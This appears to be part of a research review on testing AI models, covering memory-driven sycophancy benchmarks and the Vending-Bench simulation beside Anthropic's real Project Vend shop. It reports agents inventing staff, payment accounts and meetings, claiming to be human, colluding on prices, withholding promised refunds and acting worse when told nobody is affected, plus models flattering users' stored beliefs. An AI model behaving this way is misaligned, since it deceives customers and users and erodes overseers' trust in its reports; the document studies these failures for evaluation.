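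*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) varied memory content and prompt wording separately and found that both affect how often a model switches to a user's wrong answer, with content having a somewhat larger effect. In its synthetic conversations, a user voices a mistaken view, and the model later answers a question on which that view points to the wrong option. On moral questions, replacing the chat with the stored memories multiplied the rate of switching by 1.55 on average, and changing to the memory system's prompt multiplied it by 1.31. On science questions the factors were 2.38 and 1.84. In the main test, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions after reading the full chat and on 41.2% with a memory system that had reduced the chat to about 47 tokens. The reduction tends to keep the user's opinion and drop the assistant's objection.

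The memories in that test are about the question the model has to answer, whereas the students' profiles had nothing to do with a stranger's layover in France. The closest thing to a replication of Jain and colleagues' study has the same limitation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for one particular invented user and meant to draw the model's agreement. They count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for a challenge, and their grader matched the majority human label on 92% of a sample. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect.

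Profile-style text alone is therefore not enough to make models agree more. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, agreement depended on whether the profile matched the claim. Jain and colleagues' ten posts had no such match with anyone, which again leaves the instruction, or the mere presence of a personality description, as the explanation for their much larger rises for Claude and Gemini.

The same study includes conversations of 32,000 tokens, close to the students' average. Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points after unrelated questions and answers about science, mathematics and coding. It rose by 1.70 to 2.55 points after a conversation with an invented user, even when someone else sent the final message. The gap of 3 to 4 points is not far from the 5 points that separate real histories from UltraChat in Jain and colleagues' data. The two studies used different models, judges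 and questions, but both suggest that a conversation with a person in it makes models more agreeable than impersonal text of equal length, and that it hardly matters whether that person asks the final question.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a profile matters less when a long conversation follows it. The rise was 7.0 points for the profile alone, but the combined rise was only 2.4 when the science conversation followed the profile and 3.5 when a conversation by the same invented user did. Jain and colleagues put the question right after the profile, so their figures may fit the first message of a new chat better than one much later on.

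### More people, other questions

All the larger tests so far use invented users, so none repeats the comparison with organic context. Studies with more real people measure something else. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and for a third of them the model received summaries of the earlier sessions. How close people felt to the model changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they shared information about themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial with 1,400 American adults, most of whom had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, a challenging or a neutral assistant. The researchers set the degree of flattery in advance to study its effect on people, so the trial can't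 show whether flattery grows by itself.

*DelusionEval* (2026) does use real histories as test contexts, 677 of them from 18 people, with an average of 18.6 messages each. The researchers selected stretches in which a chatbot had already shown the behaviour they wanted to test. A rate measured on such contexts describes how a model continues a conversation that has gone wrong, but not how often ordinary use gets that far. The unselected histories of the 38 students can at least begin to answer that question.

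*Tailored to you* collected 4,960 conversations from 26 times as many people as Jain and colleagues had. Asking models for advice on the same ten quarrels, with and without each person's record as context, would repeat the advice test at a size that could settle the doubtful cases of Claude and GPT 5.1. The records would still cover only assigned topics, so they would leave out questions people raise on their own, such as a student's question about dairy calves.

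## Memory features and the invented memories used to test them

Jain and colleagues built each student's memory profile from a single summary of two weeks of chat. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by contrast, keep writing and revising notes about a user while the memory feature is on, and use them in conversations about other topics. Outsiders can't read those notes, so researchers studying how models behave with a memory store usually invent one.

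### What three products store

ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024 and has changed twice since. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version wrote notes only during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as a request to remember something, and the notes became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. The version released in 2026 relies mainly on this process and revises notes as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that she went there. OpenAI doesn't name the model that writes the notes.

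ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT looks for relevant material only when this is likely to improve a reply. The user can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but the summary leaves out details that ChatGPT may still use, and the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note made from it. To erase a fact, a user has to remove it from the summary, the saved notes, the old chats, the files and the connected apps.

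Claude used to write one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours and insert it into each new conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a newer system in which Claude saves short notes, sorted by topic, during the conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats with a tool, which adds the results to its context. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks, uses the same notes. Users can read, edit and delete every note. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, religion, politics and similar subjects, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status. When a user deletes a chat, the notes from it now remain, whereas the old system removed them.

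Google's Gemini learns from past chats by default, and users can add facts by hand, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Subscribers can also let it read their Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history through a feature called Personal Intelligence. This material often exceeds Gemini 3's context window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude, so the software selects and condenses pieces of it for each reply, which Google calls "context packing". To make Gemini forget something from an email, the user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, according to Google's help pages.

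### The memory cycle

Let M be the store, u the user's message and r the reply. Leaving out the rest of the conversation, each exchange has two steps:

r_t = f(R(u_t, M_{t−1}), u_t),

M_t = W(M_{t−1}, u_t, r_t).

R retrieves notes relevant to the message, the model f writes a reply from the notes and the message, and W writes the new store. The notation adapts that of *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which studies how outsiders can plant false memories through documents an assistant reads. W only adds notes in that paper, but here it returns a whole new store because ChatGPT and Claude also rewrite and delete notes.

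The cycle gives every user a different context for the same question. If a store recorded only fifty yes-or-no facts about a person, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible stores, more than a million billion. A tester wouldn't need to try them all if behaviour depended on a few features, such as whether the store contains a strong opinion on the subject of the question. She could sort stores into cells by those features, as in the first section, but she would need to know how often each cell occurs in real use, and the companies' pages don't give those figures.

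An assistant's mistakes can also feed back into its memory. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a man loves golf, when he is really there for his son, who plays. If Gemini then suggested a golf weekend for his birthday and he didn't object, the suggestion would stay in his chat history, and Gemini could treat it as further evidence when it next updated its notes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe such memory as "silently authoritative" because a passing remark or error can later count as established knowledge. They recommend testing whole series of interactions instead of single replies.

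A simple model shows why short tests miss this. Suppose each session adds e wrong notes on average, and the user or the software removes each existing wrong note with probability k. The expected number of wrong notes after n sessions is

E_n = (e / k) · (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ).

With e = 0.05 and k = 0.01, a store has about 0.5 wrong notes after 10 sessions, 3.2 after 100, and 5 in the long run. A tester who simulated ten sessions would see about a tenth of the wrong notes in a long-standing user's store.

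When a company releases a new model, f changes but the store remains, so the new model reads notes that an older one chose and phrased. Personal Intelligence works with every model in Gemini's menu, so the same personal data may feed different models on the same day. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system, it told anyone who found something missing to export the old notes and paste them in. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to have another company's assistant write a summary of its memories, which the user then pastes into Gemini. Gemini may therefore start with ChatGPT's description of a person. A laboratory that tests a new model only with notes the same model wrote is testing a combination that most existing users won't have on release day.

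Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's published results for memory in 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. All three tests measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory when it should. None measures whether memories make it flatter people or bring up irrelevant personal details, such as a divorce in a conversation about tax software. Anthropic's help page mentions evaluations of memory for users' safety but doesn't describe them or give results.

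### How PersistBench makes a store

Whether a memory belongs in a reply depends on the question. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a note that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013. If she asks how to buy bitcoin, the note is a good reason to skip the basics. If she asks what to invest in, it describes her experience but doesn't show that bitcoin would be a good choice now. If she wants help with a résumé, it is irrelevant.

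*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways models misuse stored memories. In cross-domain leakage, a note from one area of life inappropriately affects an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait pulls the response towards the user's view when the question calls for a neutral answer.

To make a sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented four to six notes about a user, together with a question. It then wrote variations, for instance with a stronger belief or different wording. Three other models answered each version, and a judge model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored how strongly the notes had distorted the answers. A search algorithm used these scores to decide which version to vary next. For each one it calculated

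average score + √2 · √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to that version and N the number of visits to the version it came from. The second term favours versions that the search has hardly tried, and the first brings it back to those that make models fail.

The researchers next ran the highest-scoring pairs on three more models and kept those that still caused failures. For sycophancy, one of these models, MiniMax-M2, had already taken part in the search. Kimi then added unrelated notes until the stores averaged ten. Six people shared the final check and discarded any sample that seemed unnatural. The search had produced 875 leakage pairs and 660 sycophancy pairs. Testing on the additional models and removing near-duplicates reduced these to 251 and 441. The finished test has 200 leakage samples, 200 sycophancy samples, and 100 samples in which the model should use a note.

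Each model received the whole memory store in its instructions, followed by the question, and answered three times. A sample counted as failed if the judge scored any reply at least 3 out of 5 for inappropriate influence. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy (the abstract gives 97%). The table also lists single-reply failure rates and, in its last column, the share of samples in which a model failed to use all the relevant notes, measured on one reply.

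| Model | Leakage, one reply | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one reply | Sycophancy, any of three | Useful notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 88.0% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 5% |
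| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 28.0% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o leaks little partly because it ignores notes in general, including those it should use. Claude Opus 4.5 also leaks little, but it uses nearly all the useful notes. Across the 18 models, failures to use useful notes correlate only weakly with the other two kinds of failure.

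### How selecting hard samples drives the rates

The 97% can't be used to forecast what share of a company's users with stored beliefs will get flattering answers, because of how the researchers selected their samples.

Suppose that in real use 95% of the pairs of store and question are easy, and a model fails on them 2% of the time. The other 5% are hard, and it fails on them 80% of the time. The rate that users meet is

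0.95 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.80 = 0.059,

or about 6%. Now suppose a researcher draws pairs at random, runs three similar models on each, and keeps only the pairs on which all three fail. An easy pair survives with probability 0.02³, which is 8 in a million, and a hard one with probability 0.8³, or 51%. More than 99.9% of the surviving pairs are hard, so a fourth model like the others fails on 80% of them. If a sample counts as failed when any of three replies is bad, the rate becomes

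1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

The failure rate has gone from 6% to 99%, though the model has not changed. By the measure in the first section, the distance between the selected pairs and real use is about 0.95, so the bound allows nearly any error.

PersistBench's search was less drastic than this filter and used graded scores. Its rates also partly show how much each step contributes. Counting a failure in any of three replies raised the median leakage rate from 28% to 53%. On 72 samples and five models, the second round of models raised the leakage rate by a further 15 points. It raised the sycophancy rate by only 3 points, since models were already failing on 80% to 100% of the samples the search produced. The search had already selected for sycophancy by that stage, and the study doesn't measure failure on unselected notes and questions, though Pulipaka and colleagues write that the sycophancy scenarios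 approximate the risk in deployment.

The closest thing to a rate for ordinary users comes from a control experiment, in which Pulipaka and colleagues took 50 samples of each kind, replaced each store with one from another sample and kept the question. Sycophancy fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%, and leakage fell to 2–20%. This shows that the failures come from the notes and not from the questions alone, and that they depend on a particular match between note and question, which is what the search looked for. Even the swapped stores were full of strong beliefs, so they don't give a rate for ordinary users either.

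Five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy samples on average when given no memory. The judge saw the memory notes even though the models hadn't, so it may have marked replies as sycophantic because they happened to agree with the user.

The judge adds an error of its own. On 52 leakage samples, it caught 85% of the replies that a person had marked as failures, and 68% of its accusations were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 8 of 32 acceptable replies, or 25%. With the correction from the section on the students' histories, an observed rate of 28% would shrink to

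(0.28 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.05.

A true rate of 5% isn't a credible estimate. The judge flagged only 1.5% of GPT-5.2's replies, so it can't be flagging a quarter of the good replies from every model, and its error rate evidently varies by model. But the correction does show that a single figure such as 28% is weak evidence of the true rate on its own.

The ranking of the models is more reliable. Six people compared replies from eight of the models, and their ranking closely matched the judge's, with a correlation of about −0.9 between human preference and failure rate in both categories. PersistBench is therefore useful for choosing between models, or for checking whether a change to a model's instructions helps.

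The tested models also saw every note at once, whereas some products select notes for each question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passes on only notes similar to the question in wording or meaning. At its strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the share of useful notes that models missed rose from 20% to 97%. Letting another model choose the notes cut leakage to 31% and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The failure rate therefore depends on both f and R, and a company would need to measure it with its own retrieval system.

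### MemSyco-Bench and a study that uses both benchmarks

MemSyco-Bench is a second set of invented memories. Liu and Ding used four of its tasks, with 300 samples each. In one, a stored preference might distort the answer to a factual question. In another, a preference might spread to situations where it doesn't apply. In the third, a stored claim contradicts evidence in the prompt, and the last tests whether the model uses a preference when it should.

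DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a misconceived answer to 45.2% of the factual questions when it saw the retrieved notes word for word. Where a note contradicted the evidence, it followed the note 91.7% of the time, compared with 0% without notes. Every sample in that task contains a contradiction, so the 91.7% doesn't measure how often contradictions come up. It does suggest that a model may trust an outdated note over a document the user has just pasted in. Nobody checked the judge against human judgments on these four tasks, although Liu and Ding did for their PersistBench runs.

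Their main purpose was to test whether software that inspects notes before they reach the model can reduce such faults. One system judged each note as a whole. The other split notes into smaller claims, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" became a preference and a factual claim, and passed on only the permitted parts. Over the four MemSyco-Bench tasks together, the first system lowered the failure rate by 6.7 points and the second by 8.8, but they also made the model miss useful preferences more often, by 7.6 and 5.3 points respectively. The second system missed the target Liu and Ding had set in advance, an improvement of at least 10 points with a loss of no more than 3 on any task. When a note contradicted the evidence, the model still followed it more than 82% of the time under every system that let the note through.

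On PersistBench, the more detailed system cut leakage by up to 29.5 points, depending on the model. Liu and Ding compared its selection of notes with a random selection of the same number and with a selection by relevance. It did better than either on MemSyco-Bench's factual questions, but they couldn't show any such advantage on PersistBench, where the gain may come largely from passing on fewer notes. A developer who had used only one of these benchmarks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Both consist of notes that language models or researchers made up, and the gap between either benchmark and real memory stores is larger than the gap between the two benchmarks.

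### A store that gets worse

PersistBench and MemSyco-Bench give the model a finished memory store. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the store change during the test, so it covers a simple form of the step M_t = W(M_{t−1}, u_t, r_t). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote collections of correct and misleading notes for 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy. A misleading note might record that coffee cured a migraine and leave out the limits. Another 83 cases concern tasks with tools. Their notes describe earlier jobs that appeared to go well even though someone had, for example, shared a document without checking who would see it.

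Each case has three rounds with related questions. After every round the software adds the model's reply to the store. In half the runs, a biased simulated user also comments on the reply, praising risky shortcuts and complaining about safe answers that require her to give something up. A judge then decides whether the model was misled, which includes giving overconfident advice without a suitable warning.

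The table gives the average share of misled replies for nine models, calculated from the results for each model.

| Cases and feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

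The rates on the tool tasks rise over the three rounds even without feedback, apparently because the later tasks are harder rather than because the store degrades. Xie and colleagues also ran two models on these tasks with no memory, and their rates rose too. Qwen3-32B went from 78.3% to 89.2% without memory and from 77.1% to 89.2% with it. The misleading notes make little difference on these tasks. On the questions, by contrast, they raised the first-round rate by 35 to 42 points in the three models that the researchers also tested without memory.

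The effect of feedback is easier to isolate, because the runs with and without it use the same questions. By the third round, feedback adds about 10 points on the questions and 6 on the tool tasks. Without feedback, adding the model's own replies to the store didn't make its answers to the questions worse on average. This fits the finding, from the section on self-grown conversations, that drift often levels off. But the experiment is a weak test of the loop, since the store was bad from the start and three rounds leave little time for anything to build up. A real store would more likely begin with mostly correct notes and pick up errors over months, and a real user would sometimes thank the assistant for a warning.

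Xie and colleagues also gave models a tool for correcting notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate on the questions fell from 67% to 19%, though the models also got a web search, which may account for some of the drop. ChatGPT and Claude revise their notes, so tests in which a model can only read or add to its store may overstate the harm from a bad note. However, the models got worse at spotting misleading notes as the rounds went on.

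### What invented stores leave out

PersistBench's checkers kept only stores that formed a coherent picture of a person, and Kimi wrote the extra notes so that they wouldn't interfere with the important ones. These choices make sense for a clean experiment, but they remove things that real stores contain. A real store might say that the user is vegetarian, that she asked for a recipe for roast lamb, and that she is looking for a flat in a city she moved to a year ago. OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory largely because of outdated notes like the last one. Pulipaka and colleagues concede that their samples may not capture how chaotic and ambiguous real histories are.

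These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Trivia could dilute a stored belief, because one political opinion may get less weight among 300 notes about dentists and train times than among ten notes, though a retrieval system that searches by topic would pick out the opinion anyway. Omitting stale and contradictory notes probably biases the results in the opposite direction. If models follow an old note over fresh evidence as readily as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, real users may suffer from a fault that PersistBench hardly measures.

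A person whose memory store grew over two years has had many chances to notice a strange remark in a reply and correct the memory behind it. Some people will have done so, but invented users never do. The wording of the notes also differs, because Gemini wrote PersistBench's core notes to provoke failures, while a product's memory system writes its notes to be helpful.

There are still good reasons to invent memory stores. The notes most likely to cause harm concern illness, relationships, money and beliefs, and these are also the notes people would least want in a public dataset. Nine PersistBench domains cover these subjects, and anyone can download the samples without exposing a real patient's information. Invented stores also let a researcher change one thing at a time, as Pulipaka and colleagues did when they swapped the notes and kept the questions.

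The strongest argument for invented memories is that they can help testers find rare harms. Suppose that in one conversation in 10,000, the combination of a note and a question leads a model to give dangerous medical advice. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case, and a tester would need about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. A search can produce 200 such cases in a few days. A developer can use them to fix the fault without knowing how common it is, just as an engineer can crash-test a car without knowing how many drivers hit a wall.

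To estimate how often users encounter a fault, a tester could have the product write the memory notes. She could generate a year of chats from a script like Spencer's, run the company's own memory system on them session by session, and switch to a newer model halfway through. The resulting store would reflect that system's wording and omissions, and include any outdated notes it failed to revise. Pulipaka and colleagues leave this joint test of writing and using memories to future work. The tester would have to draw the questions from a random sample rather than from a search for failures, and the generated lives would still be tidier than real ones.

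## A simulated shop and a real one: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

An agent that runs a business builds up a history of orders, emails, stock counts and its own notes, unlike the memory stores of invented people in the last section. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has produced such histories with both a simulated vending machine and a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### The simulated business

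Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave a model $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The model searches the web for wholesalers and orders from them by email. It also gives written instructions to a second agent, which stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash, as a person at the machine would. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

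GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about the companies. It also gives each product a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which says how strongly sales react to price. A program then calculates the day's sales. In its simplest form the rule is

sales = base · (1 + elasticity · (price − reference) / reference).

With a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5, the machine sells about six cans a day at $2.50. The program also adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and product variety, and adds random noise.

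The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can write to a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that it searches by meaning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. Most of those tokens must be text the agent rereads from one call to the next, since 1,000 calls with a nearly full window would use about that many. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

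### Good averages and failed runs

Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, o3-mini with $907 and GPT-4o with $335. One person worked at the task for five hours and finished with $844.

Sonnet made money in three of its five runs. Its worst run ended at $476, and the three profitable runs must have averaged at least $3,370. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, and most of these failures began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gives the expected delivery date, and that morning the agent tells its helper to stock goods that don't arrive until later in the day. The helper reports an error, which the agent could resolve by waiting a few hours, but the agents rarely did.

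One Sonnet run declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini run began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, later started writing a story about itself, noticed the date on a delivery email while writing it, and went back to selling.

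### Did a full window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's context window filled up with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet filled its window after 51 days on average but kept selling until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167. They conclude that growing input length can't fully explain why sales stopped.

That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that doesn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, because a model that uses few messages a day will both fill its window and stop selling later. The window also stays full once it fills, so an agent that fails on day 102 may be failing because its first weeks are no longer in it.

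A more direct test gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with the larger ones, but this is weak evidence because each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely. In a 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Reality*, Backlund remembered the models crashing because their context windows were very full, which is close to the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The question is still open for the models of 2025, but newer ones rarely fail this way and usually survive the whole simulated year.

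### A fridge in the office

Backlund says in the interview that the real shop started from almost the same code, with the simulated parts replaced. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context.

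The shop lost money. Anthropic plots the loss without giving a total, and the steepest drop came from metal cubes. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also passed up easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

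Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It handed out many discount codes, let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March Claudius reported discussing restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and wrote that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't do this, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's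 security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After telling staff this story, it went back to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. The instructions may have contributed, since they described Claudius as a business owner with a name, an email address and a home office. Claudius recovered through a false note it had written, so its own text shaped its later replies, as happens in self-grown conversations, but this time the effect was helpful.

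### More machines, then stores

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). During a "Happy Hour", one agent sold $50 of store credit for $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at the same price. One customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent later estimated its costs at $493,345 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for help, and cancelled the orders. Another agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, though it had no such tool.

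The shop was doing better by December, when Anthropic published a follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had become rare.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes wrote to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Cash nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. An employee persuaded Claudius that a vote on its boss's name had made the employee the boss.

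Petersson (2026) explains in the talk *Vending-Bench* that Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy by 2026 and moved on to a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by an AI agent. Both agents hired people, and neither business was doing well. The café lost 6,000 (Petersson doesn't give the currency) in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Andon Labs replaced the model with GPT-5.5. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, GPT-5.5 answered that the café made no sales outside them. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a newspaper's account of visiting the San Francisco store, which was losing money fast.

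### Failure by failure

The table sets the failures in the 2025 simulation beside those that the two organisations report from their real shops.

| Failure | Simulated business, 2025 | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a late delivery as a disaster and gives up | Common | Not reported |
| Language grows into threats or grandeur | Yes | Yes, mostly between agents |
| Makes up facts about its own situation | Yes | Yes, including staff, tools and a payment account |
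| Sets prices too low | Yes | Yes, often below cost |
| Gives discounts and presents on request | Customers can't ask | Yes, from the first month |
| Falls for impersonators and false claims | Not tested | Yes |
| Claims to be human | Not reported | One episode |

The delivery panic probably disappeared because somebody was there to answer. In the simulation, the executives and the FBI never wrote back, and the only response the agent got was an automatic reminder to continue its mission. In the office, customers could tell Claudius about delays, and Andon Labs' staff answered its questions. One of the worst outbursts in the real shops came when customers wanted refunds and Andon Labs didn't respond for a while. The boss agent filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse. The simulation had therefore shown how an agent behaves when nobody replies, which is rarer in an office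 but does happen.

Discounts were different because the simulated customers can't ask for anything. A formula sets their purchases from factors such as today's price and the weather, and they don't remember how the agent treated them last week. In the real shop, an employee who gets a discount code tells her colleagues, and they come back with it. Customers there can also change what the agent reads every day. The agent with the Happy Hour put a trust score for the customer into every message because a customer had once asked it to. Such contexts could not occur in the benchmark, so even a perfect score on it would not have shown how an agent handles haggling.

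Simulating the customers with a language model might not have helped much. Simulated users tend to be more polite and cooperative than people, and they probably wouldn't request a tungsten cube unless scripted to. Backlund and Petersson had expected their real agent to compare snack sales and adjust the stock, and hadn't planned for special orders.

### What the later benchmark took from the shop

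The second version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, describes it as building on lessons from real deployments. The new version adds delays and suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Customers can write in to complain and ask for refunds. In the interview, Backlund puts more weight on technical improvements, such as a simpler program around the model and lower running costs.

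Models in the newer simulations also showed a fault almost opposite to Claudius's. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund for a faulty item, reasoned that every dollar counted, and never paid. In a version where several agents compete, Claude models repeatedly agreed on prices with their rivals. Andon Labs' founders say they almost never saw such behaviour in recent OpenAI and Google models. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished that competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

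It is uncertain whether the same models would cheat real customers. Petersson quotes Claude Fable 5 considering whether to skip a refund because the customer was only simulated, and a model behaved worse when Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. The newer benchmark may exaggerate how ruthless an agent would be to people it could actually hurt. The 2025 benchmark did not show how generous an agent would be to people who ask nicely.

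### Did the scores predict the shop?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average in the simulation, and a few months later its successor lost money in the office. That difference alone is weak evidence of a mismatch between the two, because two of Sonnet's five simulated runs also failed to make money. Even if the simulation were perfect, a single real run would fail to make money about 40% of the time. The reasons for the office loss are better evidence, because they included bargaining customers, who played no part in the simulated failures.

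Over the following year results improved in both settings. This is consistent with the benchmark measuring something useful, but the shop's model, instructions, tools and number of agents all changed at once. Anthropic adds that employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain part of the drop in discounts. The café results are also hard to compare, because Gemini ran it during the opening publicity and GPT-5.5 ran it afterwards, when demand was different.

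Testing whether scores predict profits would require running several models in the simulation and then running each in several similar real shops. Benchmark rankings also change for reasons unrelated to shops. Opus 4.8 scored much worse than Opus 4.7, which Petersson attributes to Anthropic dropping a part of the model's training meant to teach business skills. If practice in simulated businesses raises a score that much, the score may overstate how well the model would run a real shop.

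The real shops are unusual too. Employees of AI companies knew that the shop was an experiment, and Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to trick each deployment several times a day, which it admits makes the test less realistic. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did the same with a machine in their newsroom in late 2025, and losses began within days, according to the AI Incident Database. Ordinary customers would probably joke less, though a few would seriously try to cheat, and a busy shop has many more customers than an office fridge. People also stepped in before the worst decisions took effect. A human had to approve purchases, so one agent never bought the MacBooks it had agreed to resell for $5 each to a man posing as an Andon Labs employee.

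### Copying a real shop into a simulation

Andon Labs now tries to combine the two methods by copying a running business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has accumulated, and simulating what happens from then on. Petersson says models are much less likely to recognise the copy as a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

The first use concerned a radio station that Gemini ran. Gemini had played a song closely associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times for each of four models from the same starting point. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero plays in 25 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

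A copy of this kind keeps the jokes, odd requests and old promises that no designer would have thought to invent. As with the students' histories, though, most of the models tested had to continue from a history that another model had written. As the copy runs, a growing share of its context again comes from simulated customers.

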